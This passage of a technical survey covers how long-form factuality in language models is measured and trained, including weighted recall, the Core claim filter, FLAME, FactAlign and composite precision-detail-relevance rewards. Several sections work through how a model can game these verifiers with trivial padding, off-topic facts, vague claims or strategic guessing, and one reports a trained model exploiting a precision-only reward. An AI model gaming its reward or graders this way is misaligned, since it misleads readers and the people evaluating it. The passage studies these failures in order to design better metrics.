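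They first retrieve documents about the question, from Wikipedia for biographies and from Google for LongFact. A language model then breaks the documents into short factual statements, and a clustering step merges duplicates. Another prompt rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps answer the question) and for salience (how central it is to the topic). After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

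importance = α × relevance + β × salience,

where α and β set the balance between the two. A judge then marks each reference fact as covered or not covered by the answer, and

weighted recall = total importance of the covered facts / total importance of all reference facts.

Suppose that α and β are both 1 and the reference list for Marie Curie has three facts: her two Nobel Prizes (rated 5 and 5), her birth in Warsaw (4 and 3) and her middle name (2 and 1). Their importance scores are 2, 1.25 and 0.25. An answer that mentions only the prizes has a weighted recall of 57%. One that gives her birthplace and middle name but omits the prizes gets 43%, although it covers twice as many facts.

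The salience and relevance ratings overlap more than their names suggest. The prompt defines salience as how important a fact is for answering the question, which is close to the definition of relevance.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models on 183 biographies, 200 LongFact questions and 200 questions from LongForm, a broader collection of writing tasks. The main results count every fact equally. Each cell below gives precision, then recall.

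| | Biographies | LongFact | LongForm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% / 5.0% | 35.9% / 30.3% | 22.7% / 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.0% / 9.9% | 34.4% / 31.8% | 27.7% / 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3% / 3.0% | 36.5% / 34.7% | 20.1% / 4.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.9% / 4.8% | 35.5% / 37.9% | 20.7% / 6.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% / 9.1% | 38.6% / 42.6% | 33.4% / 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1% / 10.9% | 28.6% / 44.4% | 24.5% / 8.3% |

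The paper concludes that current models do much better on precision than on recall. That is true of all six models on biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six have higher recall than precision. The paper's text also says that GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 44.4% and the lowest precision on LongFact, but in the paper's tables it has an F1 of 36.8% and the highest precision. Gemini had the lowest precision, and the 44.4% is Gemini's recall.

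The very low recall on biographies, about one reference fact in nine for even the best model, deserves some suspicion. The model that extracts the reference facts is prompted to look for new insights or something unusual about the topic and to avoid general statements, so its list will contain details that many good biographies omit. Precision has a related problem, because the judge checks claims only against the retrieved documents. The comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the percentages.

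Those comparisons suggest that longer answers are neither necessary nor sufficient for good coverage. On LongFact, Gemini made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o-mini about 38. Gemini's recall was only 1.8 points higher, or about one more reference fact in every seven or eight answers, and its precision was 10 points lower. Qwen made slightly more claims than GPT-4o-mini, but its recall was 8 points lower. On biographies, the two Llama models made almost the same number of claims, yet the larger one covered twice as many reference facts. These results show that counting claims is a poor substitute for checking which facts an answer contains, but because they compare different models, they don't show what would happen if one model wrote more.

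Jafari and colleagues also ranked the reference facts by importance and measured recall on the top one, the top five and the full list. The models covered the few most important facts better than the full list. This is reassuring for readers who want the essentials, but a recall score that weights all facts equally would not show it.

Reference lists take a lot of work to build, and they carry over any gaps or errors in the documents. As an easier alternative for training, Li and colleagues have proposed measuring recall against verified facts that the starting model can already produce.

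### Claims that add nothing

Repeated or trivial claims can inflate a count of supported claims. Jiang and colleagues point out that an answer that says "Biden is a human" ten times has perfect precision under FActScore. It would also have perfect F1@10. Their filter, Core, runs between the splitting and checking steps and keeps only distinct, informative claims.

Core treats this as an optimisation problem. Each claim i gets a weight wᵢ and a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the claim stays and 0 if it goes. A solver finds the selection that maximises

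w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

under two conditions. If one claim implies another, the selection can't contain both. And a minimum share of the selected claims must follow from the sentence they came from, because the splitting step sometimes introduces errors.

The weights measure how surprising a claim is to someone who knows only trivial facts about the subject. For a biography, the trivial facts might be that the subject is a person, exists and breathes. Each claim's weight is the negative logarithm of its probability given those facts, as estimated by a language model trained to judge whether one statement implies another. A probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives a weight of 4.6. Core discards claims that the trivial facts already imply.

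For a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, the splitter might produce four claims: that he was a pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he had that role on Apollo 11, and that he had it on Apollo 11 in 1969. Core keeps only the last, because it implies the other three. This makes the check stricter. If the answer gave the year as 1968, precision would be three out of four without Core and zero out of one with it.

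Jiang and colleagues also tested Core on normal, trivial and repetitive answers from Mistral-7B in three domains other than biographies. The figures show precision before and after the filter.

| | Normal answers | Trivial answers | Repetitive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture and entertainment | 81.5% → 79.7% | 88.7% → 40.4% | 87.9% → 26.4% |
| Geography | 79.9% → 78.3% | 86.7% → 53.7% | 84.9% → 32.7% |
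| Medicine | 83.4% → 71.3% | 83.6% → 4.2% | 87.3% → 1.8% |

Before filtering, both kinds of bad answer outscored the normal ones in every domain, though only barely for trivial answers in medicine. After filtering, the bad answers all scored much lower. The filter isn't perfect, since trivial answers in geography still scored above 50% and normal medical answers lost 12 points.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in a set of biographies, then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough of these additions, the altered biographies scored higher on FActScore than the originals, but they never did with Core.

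Claims also repeat in biographies from models that weren't trained to cheat. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, applied Core to biographies from 12 such models. The average number of claims fell from 43.5 to 24.0, while FActScore barely changed, from 33.0% to 32.3%. Much of the overlap comes from the splitting step, which can turn one sentence about an actor's role in *Schindler's List* into several partly repetitive claims, plus the claim that *Schindler's List* is a film.

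Redundant claims hardly affect precision, because they were about as accurate as the rest, but they greatly affect any metric that counts claims. An answer with 43 claims may contain only 24 distinct pieces of information, and a model could reach its target K sooner by phrasing sentences so that they split into more claims. Wanner and colleagues used a splitter designed to produce very small claims, so the overlap in VeriScore's lists is probably lower. Still, applying a filter like Core first makes a count of supported claims more informative.

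### What a model can still exploit

Applying these metrics to the same answers shows which tricks each metric fails to detect. Suppose each claim in the ten-claim example, if true, matches one of ten facts on a reference list. The table compares the full answer with three attempts to get a better score. Each trivial or off-topic claim is 99% likely to be true.

| Answer | Factual precision | F1@10 | F1@10 after Core | Recall against the list |
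|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten claims | 71.1% | 71.1% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Surest claim only | 99.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 9.9% |
| Ten trivial facts | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Five surest claims plus five off-topic facts | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 46.1% |

F1@K penalises answers that are too short but not answers that are padded. Core removes trivial padding but leaves substantial off-topic facts, like the paragraphs on immigration law in the answer about Leon Wildes. SAFE includes a relevance check meant to catch such claims, but Song and colleagues left it out of VeriScore, partly because they found that it also discarded claims worth checking. Jiang and colleagues offer an optional relevance weight for Core, which would remove the facts in the last row if the judge recognised them as off-topic.

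Padding earns no credit when an answer is scored against a reference list, but recall alone doesn't penalize errors. A model that didn't know someone's birth year could offer several, and the judge might accept one. Combining recall with precision reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. If every true claim matches a fact on the list, the F1 score is again 2S / (T + K), where K is now the length of the list. A guess still raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score.

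Vagueness is harder to catch. Replacing the exact date in the weakest of the ten claims with "in the early twentieth century" raises F1@10 to 77.6%, the same gain as in precision. Core wouldn't prevent this, because the vaguer claim isn't trivial and the answer contains no more specific claim that implies it. Recall against a reference list would fall from 71.1% to 68.1%, because the judge is told to count a fact as covered only if the answer states or clearly implies it, and a rough period doesn't imply a date. However, this recall measure can only detect the loss of details that are on the list.

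## The case for separate accuracy and preference signals

F1@K and recall against a reference list measure only the facts in an answer. A dull, badly organised answer can score well on both, and neither is much use when the prompt asks for a poem. Preference models respond to dullness and disorder but miss factual errors. Some researchers have concluded that no single score can cover both accuracy and overall quality, so training needs two. A claim verifier scores accuracy, but only on prompts that ask for facts, while a preference model scores overall quality on every prompt. The developer balances the two by choosing how many examples of each kind to include in the training data.

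### Ranking answers by accuracy

The accuracy signal came first, in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), where Tian, Mitchell and colleagues introduced FactTune. They sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people from Llama-1-7B, an early open model, and compared every biography with the other nine. This gave up to 45 DPO pairs per person, with the more accurate biography as the preferred answer in each. They did the same with six answers to each question about 150 medical conditions.

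One version of FactTune ranks answers by FActScore. The other uses the model's confidence, so it needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and the model answers it 20 times. If 15 of the answers are "the cello", the claim scores 0.75. A claim that he plays the flute would also score 0.75, because the method measures how consistent the model's answers are without comparing them with the claim.

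The table gives correct facts, then incorrect facts, per answer.

| | Before DPO | Pairs ranked by FActScore | Pairs ranked by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.8 / 12.2 | 14.8 / 3.8 | 10.6 / 2.9 |
| Llama-1, medical questions | 10.8 / 6.3 | 10.9 / 4.5 | 12.3 / 6.9 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.2 / 5.2 | 17.1 / 2.0 | 11.3 / 2.1 |
| Llama-2, medical questions | 11.8 / 6.8 | 12.5 / 3.5 | 11.4 / 4.8 |

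Ranking by FActScore removed errors in every case without reducing the number of correct facts. Rewarding precision should push models to say less, but that pressure may have been weak here because all the candidate answers were already short paragraphs. Ranking by confidence worked less well: it cut the correct facts in Llama-1's biographies by 23%, and on medical questions it left Llama-1 with more errors than before.

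People hired to check Llama-1's biographies against Wikipedia also found that accuracy rose from 58% to 85% with the FActScore version, so the gain did not come merely from exploiting the verifier's errors. But GPT-4 judged the new answers less conversational for 31 of 40 Llama-1 questions, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order. Tian and colleagues did not measure which answers people would prefer, and they left open how to combine accuracy rankings with ordinary preference training.

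Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) took up that question in *FLAME* with the much larger Llama-2-70B. They measured each model's win rate on AlpacaEval and its factual precision on biographies, using FActScore. Training on quality pairs alone raised the win rate from 27.1% to 50% (this model is the comparison baseline, so it scores 50% by definition), but precision fell from 44.7% to 42.3% and the biographies grew by 22%. Training the same starting model on accuracy pairs alone raised precision to 47.1%, but the win rate reached only 40.8%.

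### Why training answers should come from the model itself

Before combining the two kinds of pairs, Lin and colleagues ran a pilot on Llama-2-7B to find out where training answers should come from. They had the pre-trained model write biographies with and without retrieved Wikipedia passages, then trained on these biographies in several ways.

| Training | FActScore | Correct / incorrect facts |
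|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| None, but with Wikipedia passages supplied | 55.4% | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| Imitating its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| Imitating biographies written with passages | 35.7% | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO preferring biographies written with passages | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

The biographies written with Wikipedia at hand were much more accurate, yet training on them made the model less accurate. DPO on these texts was especially harmful, leading to about 11 more errors per biography than the starting model made. Lin and colleagues suggest that these biographies contain details the model doesn't know, so training on them teaches it to write such details even when it has no Wikipedia passages and has to invent them.

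*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) reports a more general pattern behind this. When a model gets a question beyond its knowledge, it tends to copy the kind of answer its training examples gave to other unfamiliar questions. In one experiment, the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions in the training data all had B or C as the answer, and the trained model drifted towards B and C on new unfamiliar questions, whatever the right answer was. By the same logic, a model trained on detailed answers to unfamiliar questions will later give detailed but wrong answers to other unfamiliar questions.

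Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw the same effect in *Mask-DPO* with a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. The share of correct sentences on their test rose from 49.2% to 77.5% when the preferred answers came from the model itself, but fell to 39.4% when the model was given a reference document to write them.

### How FLAME combines the two signals

In the first step of the full FLAME recipe, the model classifies each prompt by whether it calls for factual knowledge from Wikipedia. For example, a request for a brief history of coffee counts as fact-based, unlike a request for a story about a pig's trip to the moon. The model classified 1,013 of the 3,200 prompts in the starting set as fact-based.

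In the first stage of training, the model imitates example answers. People write the examples for prompts that don't need facts. For fact-based prompts, the pre-trained model writes ten answers itself after seeing five similar prompts with human answers. It therefore learns the form of a good answer from people but takes the content from what it learned in pre-training.

The second stage uses DPO. The model writes four answers to each of 20,000 more prompts. A preference model, the same language model with a grading prompt, rates each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it follows the instruction. For fact-based prompts, a second reward model, a claim verifier, also calculates factual precision. The best and worst answers on each scale form a pair, giving 18,603 quality pairs and 4,211 accuracy pairs.

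Lin and colleagues discard any accuracy pair whose two answers differ by more than 0.5 in quality. Without this filter, training could reward a curt, unhelpful answer for avoiding mistakes. Training then draws equally from the quality set and the smaller accuracy set, so each accuracy pair comes up about four times as often as each quality pair.

| First stage | DPO pairs | Win rate | Biography FActScore | Correct / incorrect facts |
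|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | None | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 / 26.8 |
| Human answers | Quality | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 |
| Human answers | Accuracy | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 |
| Human answers | Both | 51.7% | 44.9% | 23.7 / 30.3 |
| Human and own answers | Quality | 50.4% | 46.3% | 24.0 / 28.7 |
| Human and own answers (FLAME) | Both | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 |

FLAME scored 5.6 points higher on FActScore than the standard recipe, which trains on human answers and quality pairs, and had a 51.2% win rate against it. Its biographies averaged slightly more correct facts and 6.5 fewer errors. These results are the main evidence that a developer can have both accuracy and appeal. However, when Amatya and colleagues later retrained FLAME, they confirmed the gain in precision but not the preserved win rate.

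On biographies, switching to self-written answers for fact-based prompts in the first stage accounts for 4.0 of the 5.6 points of improvement, and adding accuracy pairs accounts for the remaining 1.6. On the fact-based questions in AlpacaEval, the first stage adds 2.3 points and the accuracy pairs add 4.8. The accuracy pairs therefore seem to matter more for varied questions than for biographies.

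FLAME achieved this gain without writing less about every subject. In the examples that Lin and colleagues give, it writes a detailed biography of Ji Sung, a well-known actor, and a short one of Marianne McAndrew, a more obscure actor. The standard recipe's biography of McAndrew is long and full of errors.

When Lin and colleagues made accuracy pairs from every prompt, instead of only from prompts that ask for facts, precision rose from 45.0% to 46.8%, but the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%. This supports judging accuracy only when a prompt asks for facts.

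The other test ranked the fact-based pairs by quality plus five times precision, instead of by precision alone. Win rate and precision barely changed, at 50.1% and 45.1%. So it may be enough to measure accuracy separately, even if the developer then adds the result to a quality score. A single rating from a person or a preference model would still be inadequate, because these ratings give errors too little weight.

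One drawback of FLAME's quality filter is that it removes the pairs in which one answer is more accurate and the other is clearly better written. These are the cases where a developer most needs to decide how much weight to give accuracy. FLAME never sets that weight explicitly; it depends on how often training draws from each set of pairs.

### Labelling answers and sentences

*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) also mixes accuracy data with general preferences, but its accuracy signal rewards detail. It uses Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that doesn't need pairs of answers. Each answer is labeled desirable or undesirable, and training makes the desirable ones more likely.

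A factual answer counts as desirable if its F1@100 is above 0.75. Even a flawless answer with 60 claims counts as undesirable, because it scores exactly 0.75 (120/160). Huang and Chen also label each sentence, counting it as desirable only if the verifier supports all of its claims. The model thus learns to write long answers and avoid false sentences. General preference data from UltraFeedback keeps it useful on other tasks. After each of three rounds, the researchers score a new batch of answers from the updated model.

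The table shows results before and after training on LongFact. MT-Bench is a general test in which GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10.

| | F1@100 | Factual precision | Claims per answer | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 61.7% → 86.5% | 77.4% → 79.6% | 66.8 → 135.1 | 4.41 → 5.70 |
| Phi3-Mini | 66.9% → 82.3% | 74.4% → 78.3% | 81.5 → 106.7 | 6.58 → 6.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0% → 87.3% | 71.9% → 78.5% | 121.5 → 132.6 | 7.38 → 7.44 |

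Gemma improved mainly by writing twice as many claims at nearly the same precision. The test prompts asked for as much detail as possible, which suits this method, but a reader who wanted a quick summary might not welcome the extra claims. Llama-3 already wrote long answers, and its precision rose by 6.6 points.

FactAlign provides stronger evidence than FLAME that factuality data and general preference data work better together than alone. After one round of training on both, Gemma's precision was 78.4%. With general preference data alone, the model's F1@100 rose above its starting level, but precision fell to 69.9%. With factuality data alone, precision fell to 65.7% and the model often repeated itself. Amatya and colleagues likewise found no gain when they retrained FactAlign without the general data.

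Huang and Chen could also adjust the balance directly. They labelled some answers by precision and others by recall, and changing the proportions shifted the trained model's answers along a range from careful to comprehensive.

### Keeping length out of the comparison

Any method that ranks whole answers by precision has to account for length, because the more precise answer in a pair is often the shorter one. A model trained with DPO can learn brevity more easily than accuracy.

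Human preferences create the opposite problem because raters tend to prefer longer answers. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) added a length penalty to DPO to counter this. At the same average length, win rates were close to 20% higher on chatbot conversations and close to 15% higher on summaries of Reddit posts.

Chen and colleagues at Meta changed the data instead, using the length-matched pairs mentioned earlier. They started with ten answers to each of 4,000 prompts and, for each prompt, chose the two that differed most in precision while meeting the 10% limit on length and the 10-point minimum on precision. That left about 3,700 pairs.

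This rule does more than stop DPO from learning brevity. Suppose that both answers make the same number of claims per word, and that the rejected answer has T claims with precision P. The preferred answer then has at least 0.9T claims, with precision above P + 0.1, so it has more than

0.9T × (P + 0.1)

supported claims. That exceeds the rejected answer's total, T × P, whenever P is below 0.9. P must be below 0.9, or the preferred answer could not beat it by more than 10 points. The preferred answer therefore always contains more true claims as well as a higher share of them. The guarantee fails if the preferred answer is vaguer, because it may then use the same number of words to make fewer claims.

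Two answers can also differ in more than length. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) examined DPO as a way of teaching models new facts. On all three models, ordinary DPO gave worse results than skipping DPO. The drop was more than 30 times larger when 13% of the rejected answers were factually wrong than when 73% were. A pair in which both answers are correct can only teach style. The paper proposes swapping the labels on those pairs and weighting them so that the lessons about style cancel out. This gave better results than ordinary DPO on all three models.

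Even when one answer in a pair is more accurate than the other, DPO trains some sentences in the wrong direction. Suppose each answer has 20 sentences, and the preferred one is 80% correct and the other 60%. DPO raises the probability of the four false sentences in the first and lowers that of the 12 true sentences in the second, which makes 16 errors in 40 sentences. Gu and colleagues leave such sentences out of the calculation. On their own test, this raised the share of correct sentences from 68.4% with ordinary DPO to 77.5%. On biographies, precision rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, but the number of correct facts fell from 16.8 to 12.2, so a cleaner accuracy signal does not necessarily preserve detail.

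### Reward models that err on the low side

A separate accuracy signal is only as reliable as the judge that produces it. In FLAME, the claim verifier's ranking of answers by number of errors had a correlation of just 0.34 with a ranking based on human annotations. Accepting a false claim is likely to do more harm than rejecting a true one, because it rewards the model for making things up, whereas rejecting a true claim may teach the model to leave out something useful.

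Kang and colleagues therefore designed what they call conservative reward models. FActScore was too slow to use during online training, so they trained a reward model to predict the score instead. It gives an answer 2 points for each true fact and takes away 3 for each false one. A claim with probability p of being true adds an expected

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

points, which is positive if p is above 60%. Unlike the threshold under precision, this one stays the same however accurate the rest of the answer is. In the earlier ten-claim example, the model would do best to state the first six claims, and the seventh would make no difference.

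The source of the reward model's training data determines which way it errs. Kang and colleagues built two reward models from Llama-2-7B. They trained one on answers by GPT-3.5, which has broader knowledge, so some details unfamiliar to Llama-2-7B were true and earned high scores. As a result, that reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar details in general, including invented ones. They trained the other, conservative one on Llama-2-7B's own answers, which are usually wrong on unfamiliar topics, so it learned to score unfamiliar details low.

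In tests on biographies and plot summaries, the language model produced about the same number of true facts with either reward model, but far fewer false ones with the conservative reward model. It also wrote less about obscure subjects. When asked about *Sam and Friends* before training, it invented a small yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy, but after training it wrote only that this was a series of short puppet films. Kang and colleagues did not measure whether readers preferred such answers, so their method improves the accuracy signal but does not replace the quality signal.

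### Accuracy training on a finished chatbot

Lin and colleagues started from a pre-trained model that had not yet been tuned as a chatbot, but most developers would like to make an existing chatbot more accurate. Chen and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using their length-matched pairs and no quality pairs. Their results are averages over six benchmarks.

| | Factual precision | Supported claims | Win rate over original |
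|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| After imitating its most precise answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| After DPO as well | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |

Precision rose by 22.8 points, and the new answers contained more true claims than the originals, so the length rule apparently worked. But GPT-4o, the judge, chose the new answers only 37.8% of the time.

Shorter answers probably don't explain the loss. Dividing supported claims by precision suggests about 31 claims per answer after the imitation stage and 38 after DPO, and the imitation-stage model had performed about as well as the original despite making fewer claims. A drop in relevance is a more plausible explanation. The win rate was 48.3% on biographies, where almost any fact about the person is relevant, and 30.1% on the hard questions from Factory. Chen and colleagues attributed a similar loss in their online training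 to less relevant facts, though they did not test this explanation for DPO.

The result supports the view that accuracy training needs a separate quality signal. It does not refute FLAME, because it leaves out half of the method. It also suggests that a chatbot's earlier preference training does not prevent accuracy training from making its answers less appealing. Tian and colleagues had found that FactTune reduced errors in Llama-2-Chat, which had already had preference training, with little loss of correct facts. But they counted only facts, so they would not have detected a loss of appeal.

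Chen and colleagues also had trouble with FLAME's first step. They asked a language model to pick out fact-seeking questions from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations, but got many poor ones, so they had a model write new questions instead. A developer who wants to judge accuracy only where it matters may therefore find everyday prompts hard to sort.

Offline pairs also go out of date, because they compare answers the model wrote before training. As the model improves, it stops making the mistakes in the rejected answers and may develop new habits, such as drifting off topic, that no pair covers. Huang and Chen found that more than one pass over the same answers made the model worse, while three rounds with new answers raised F1@100 from 77.1% to 86.5%. But new answers help only if the reward covers what readers care about. Chen and colleagues used new answers throughout an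 online run that rewarded only precision, and the model's answers still became less appealing.

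## The case for rewarding detail and relevance alongside precision

Chen and colleagues at Meta concluded that a reward for precision alone is incomplete. Readers want answers that are accurate, detailed and on topic, but a model rewarded only for accuracy can give up detail and relevance without losing reward. On this view, the trade-off between precision and informativeness comes mostly from the reward, and the remedy is to measure detail and relevance and add them to the score. FLAME also has a signal for quality, but it keeps its two signals in separate sets of training pairs. A composite reward combines the measures into one number, so the developer has to specify how much accuracy a gain in detail or relevance is worth.

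### Separate rewards for separate errors

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested an early form of this idea in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. T5-large, a small model, wrote answers from supplied passages, and annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive text, facts that the passages did not support, and missing information. The researchers then trained a reward model for each type of error. Each sub-sentence (text between commas or semicolons) earned 0.3 points if it was relevant and lost 0.3 if it was not. Each sentence gained or lost 0.5 points depending on whether its facts were correct, and the whole answer received a completeness score with a weight of 0.3.

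These rewards are summed over the answer rather than averaged, so a new sentence doesn't have to be more reliable than the ones before it to raise the total. Suppose a sentence has no commas and its facts pass the check with probability p. Its factuality reward then averages p − 0.5. Ignoring any effect on completeness, a relevant sentence raises the total if p is above 20%, while an irrelevant one does so only if p is above 80%.

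Wu and colleagues also trained the model with one reward missing at a time. The scores below come from the reward models themselves.

| Training | Relevant sub-sentences | Factual sentences | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.07 | 97 |
| All three rewards | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
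| No factuality reward | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied large parts of the passages into its answers. Without the factuality reward, it answered directly, ignored the passages and made more things up. In both cases, the quality that was no longer rewarded fell below its starting level, so the two remaining rewards were not enough to maintain it.

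Specific questions are also easier to judge than overall quality. The completeness model matched human comparisons 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for a model trained on overall preferences. But when people compared whole answers, the three-reward model had only a small advantage over one trained with ordinary RLHF. They preferred the three-reward model in 30.5% of cases and the RLHF model in 24.5%, and called the rest a tie.

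### Precision, detail and relevance in one formula

Chen and colleagues replaced the human annotations with a claim verifier and a language-model judge. For an answer with T claims, of which F are supported, their reward is

F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W,

where W is 1 if the judge prefers the answer to the base model's answer and 0 if it doesn't. The base model here is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before any factuality training. It also acts as the judge, writing its own answer to the question and then comparing the two. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format scores −1. Later studies, such as *Only Say What You Know*, use this reward as a baseline.

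Chen and colleagues added one to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. This also changes the incentive. Adding a claim with probability p of being true changes the expected precision term by

(p − F / (T + 1)) / (T + 2),

so the term rises whenever p is greater than F / (T + 1). That threshold is always lower than the answer's precision, F / T. After a single claim that is 99% certain, for instance, it is only 49.5%. The next table applies the formula to the earlier ten-claim example, treating F as its expected value.

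| Claims stated | F / (T + 1) | With detail term, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.564 |
| 4 | 0.762 | 0.919 |
| 5 | 0.768 | 0.941 |
| 6 | 0.759 | 0.943 |
| 7 | 0.739 | 0.932 |
| 10 | 0.646 | 0.856 |

Plain precision is highest with one claim, and the smoothed version is highest with five. Adding the detail term raises the best number of claims to six. But smoothing matters much less for long answers. The base model's answers average about 46 claims, and at that length the extra 1 added by smoothing lowers the threshold by only about 2%.

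The effect of the detail term doesn't fade in this way. If the precision term is Q, the detail term lowers the threshold for a new claim from Q to about Q² / (Q + λ). With Q at 0.70, the threshold is 0.61 when λ is 0.1 and 0.69 when λ is 0.01. The threshold doesn't depend on the answer's length because the detail term is logarithmic. If the bonus were instead a fixed amount per supported claim, one more false claim would reduce precision less as the answer grew, but the bonus for a true claim wouldn't shrink. A long enough answer would then gain from any claim with some chance of being true.

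Neither precision nor the detail term discourages irrelevant facts, which is why the reward needs W. The facts about immigration law that padded the earlier answer about Leon Wildes would raise both. Chen and colleagues also imagine a useless model that would score very well on both measures by reciting the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

### What each term changed

Chen and colleagues trained the model with five versions of the reward to test its terms separately. They averaged the results over six benchmarks and used GPT-4o to judge the win rate against the base model.

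| Reward | λ | μ | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
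| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The paper warns that rewarding precision alone leads to much shorter, less detailed answers. In its own precision-only run, the model exploited the reward by giving irrelevant answers instead. The total number of claims fell from about 46 to 40, but only because the model made fewer unsupported ones.

Adding a small reward for detail further raised precision and the number of supported claims, but cut the win rate to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found that the answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. The rise from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims is surprisingly large, because at this weight it adds only about 0.002 to the detail term, far too little to justify the extra claims by itself. The gain in precision adds about 0.05 to the reward. The detail reward may have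 pushed the model towards general facts, which raise precision anyway, or the two runs may have differed partly by chance.

The relevance term had the clearest benefit. Compared with rewarding precision alone, adding it raised the win rate by 10.9 points, but lowered precision by 1.6 points and reduced the number of supported claims by one per answer. Chen and colleagues chose this version, with λ at zero, as their main model. Their best result therefore supports rewarding relevance much more than rewarding detail.

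The version with all three reward terms and the smaller detail weight averaged 45.6 claims per answer, the same as the base model, but 32.8 of them were supported, up from 23.5. Making fewer claims can't explain that improvement, although making safer or vaguer ones might.

The model trained with the larger detail weight made about 21 more claims per answer than the main model. Around 71% of the additional claims were supported, close to the share in the main model's answers, but the win rate fell from 54.4% to 45.7%. Language-model judges often favour longer answers, so this drop suggests that much of the new material was off topic.

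The main model's results also differ widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. On LongFact, precision rose from 60.0% to 79.4% with almost no change in the number of supported claims, and the win rate was 65.2%. On the hard questions from Factory, supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2, but the win rate was only 47.1%. The base model gave few correct facts on those questions, so some of the added claims may be background information.

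The paper's sample answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York show both the benefits and a weakness. Before training, the model named a founder, gave a figure for yearly emergency visits and listed the philosopher W. V. O. Quine as a psychiatrist on the staff. After training, it left these out and added the hospital's address. But it gave both the address and the founding date twice, and repetition can raise F if the verifier doesn't merge duplicates.

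The relevance term is weak in theory. Suppose 28 of an answer's 40 claims are supported. Adding ten filler claims, each 99% likely to be true, would raise the precision term by 0.06. With μ at 0.1, going from an even chance of winning the comparison to a certain loss would lower the reward by only 0.05, so padding would still increase the reward overall. In practice the term worked better than this suggests, perhaps because a model usually learns to pad a little at a time. One filler claim adds only 0.007, while losing a comparison instead of winning it lowers the reward by 0.1. However, the term did not eliminate padding, as Amatya and colleagues found filler in biographies from their shorter rerun of this method.

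Chen and colleagues used different judges for training and testing, so the higher win rate does not just reflect the quirks of one judge. But language-model judges share some biases, and nobody checked the answers by hand.

### Counting claims or asking which answer is more informative

Brevity does become a problem under other rewards. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave each long answer one point if the verifier found every claim supported and none otherwise. They subtracted up to 0.2 points for poor formatting. They also subtracted 0.2 if the answer only just covered the question, 0.1 if it included some additional information, and nothing if it was rich in information. Turning a thin answer into a rich one therefore raises the expected reward only if the chance of getting every claim right falls by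 less than 20 percentage points.

That penalty did not prevent shorter answers. On LongFact, the small model Qwen3-4B went from 22.6 claims per answer to 14.7, while the share of correct claims rose from 89.9% to 97.3%. These figures imply that it lost six correct claims per answer to remove about two false ones. The trade was much better on biographies, where the number of claims fell from 16.6 to 8.0 and accuracy rose from 28.7% to 75.7%. The model gained about one correct claim per biography and dropped about ten false ones.

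Wang and colleagues then tried two replacements for the thin-content penalty. The claim-count ratio was

min(claims in the new answer / claims in the starting model's answer, 1),

and the informativeness win rate gave one point if a judge found the new answer more informative than the starting model's. The judge was supposed to ignore accuracy.

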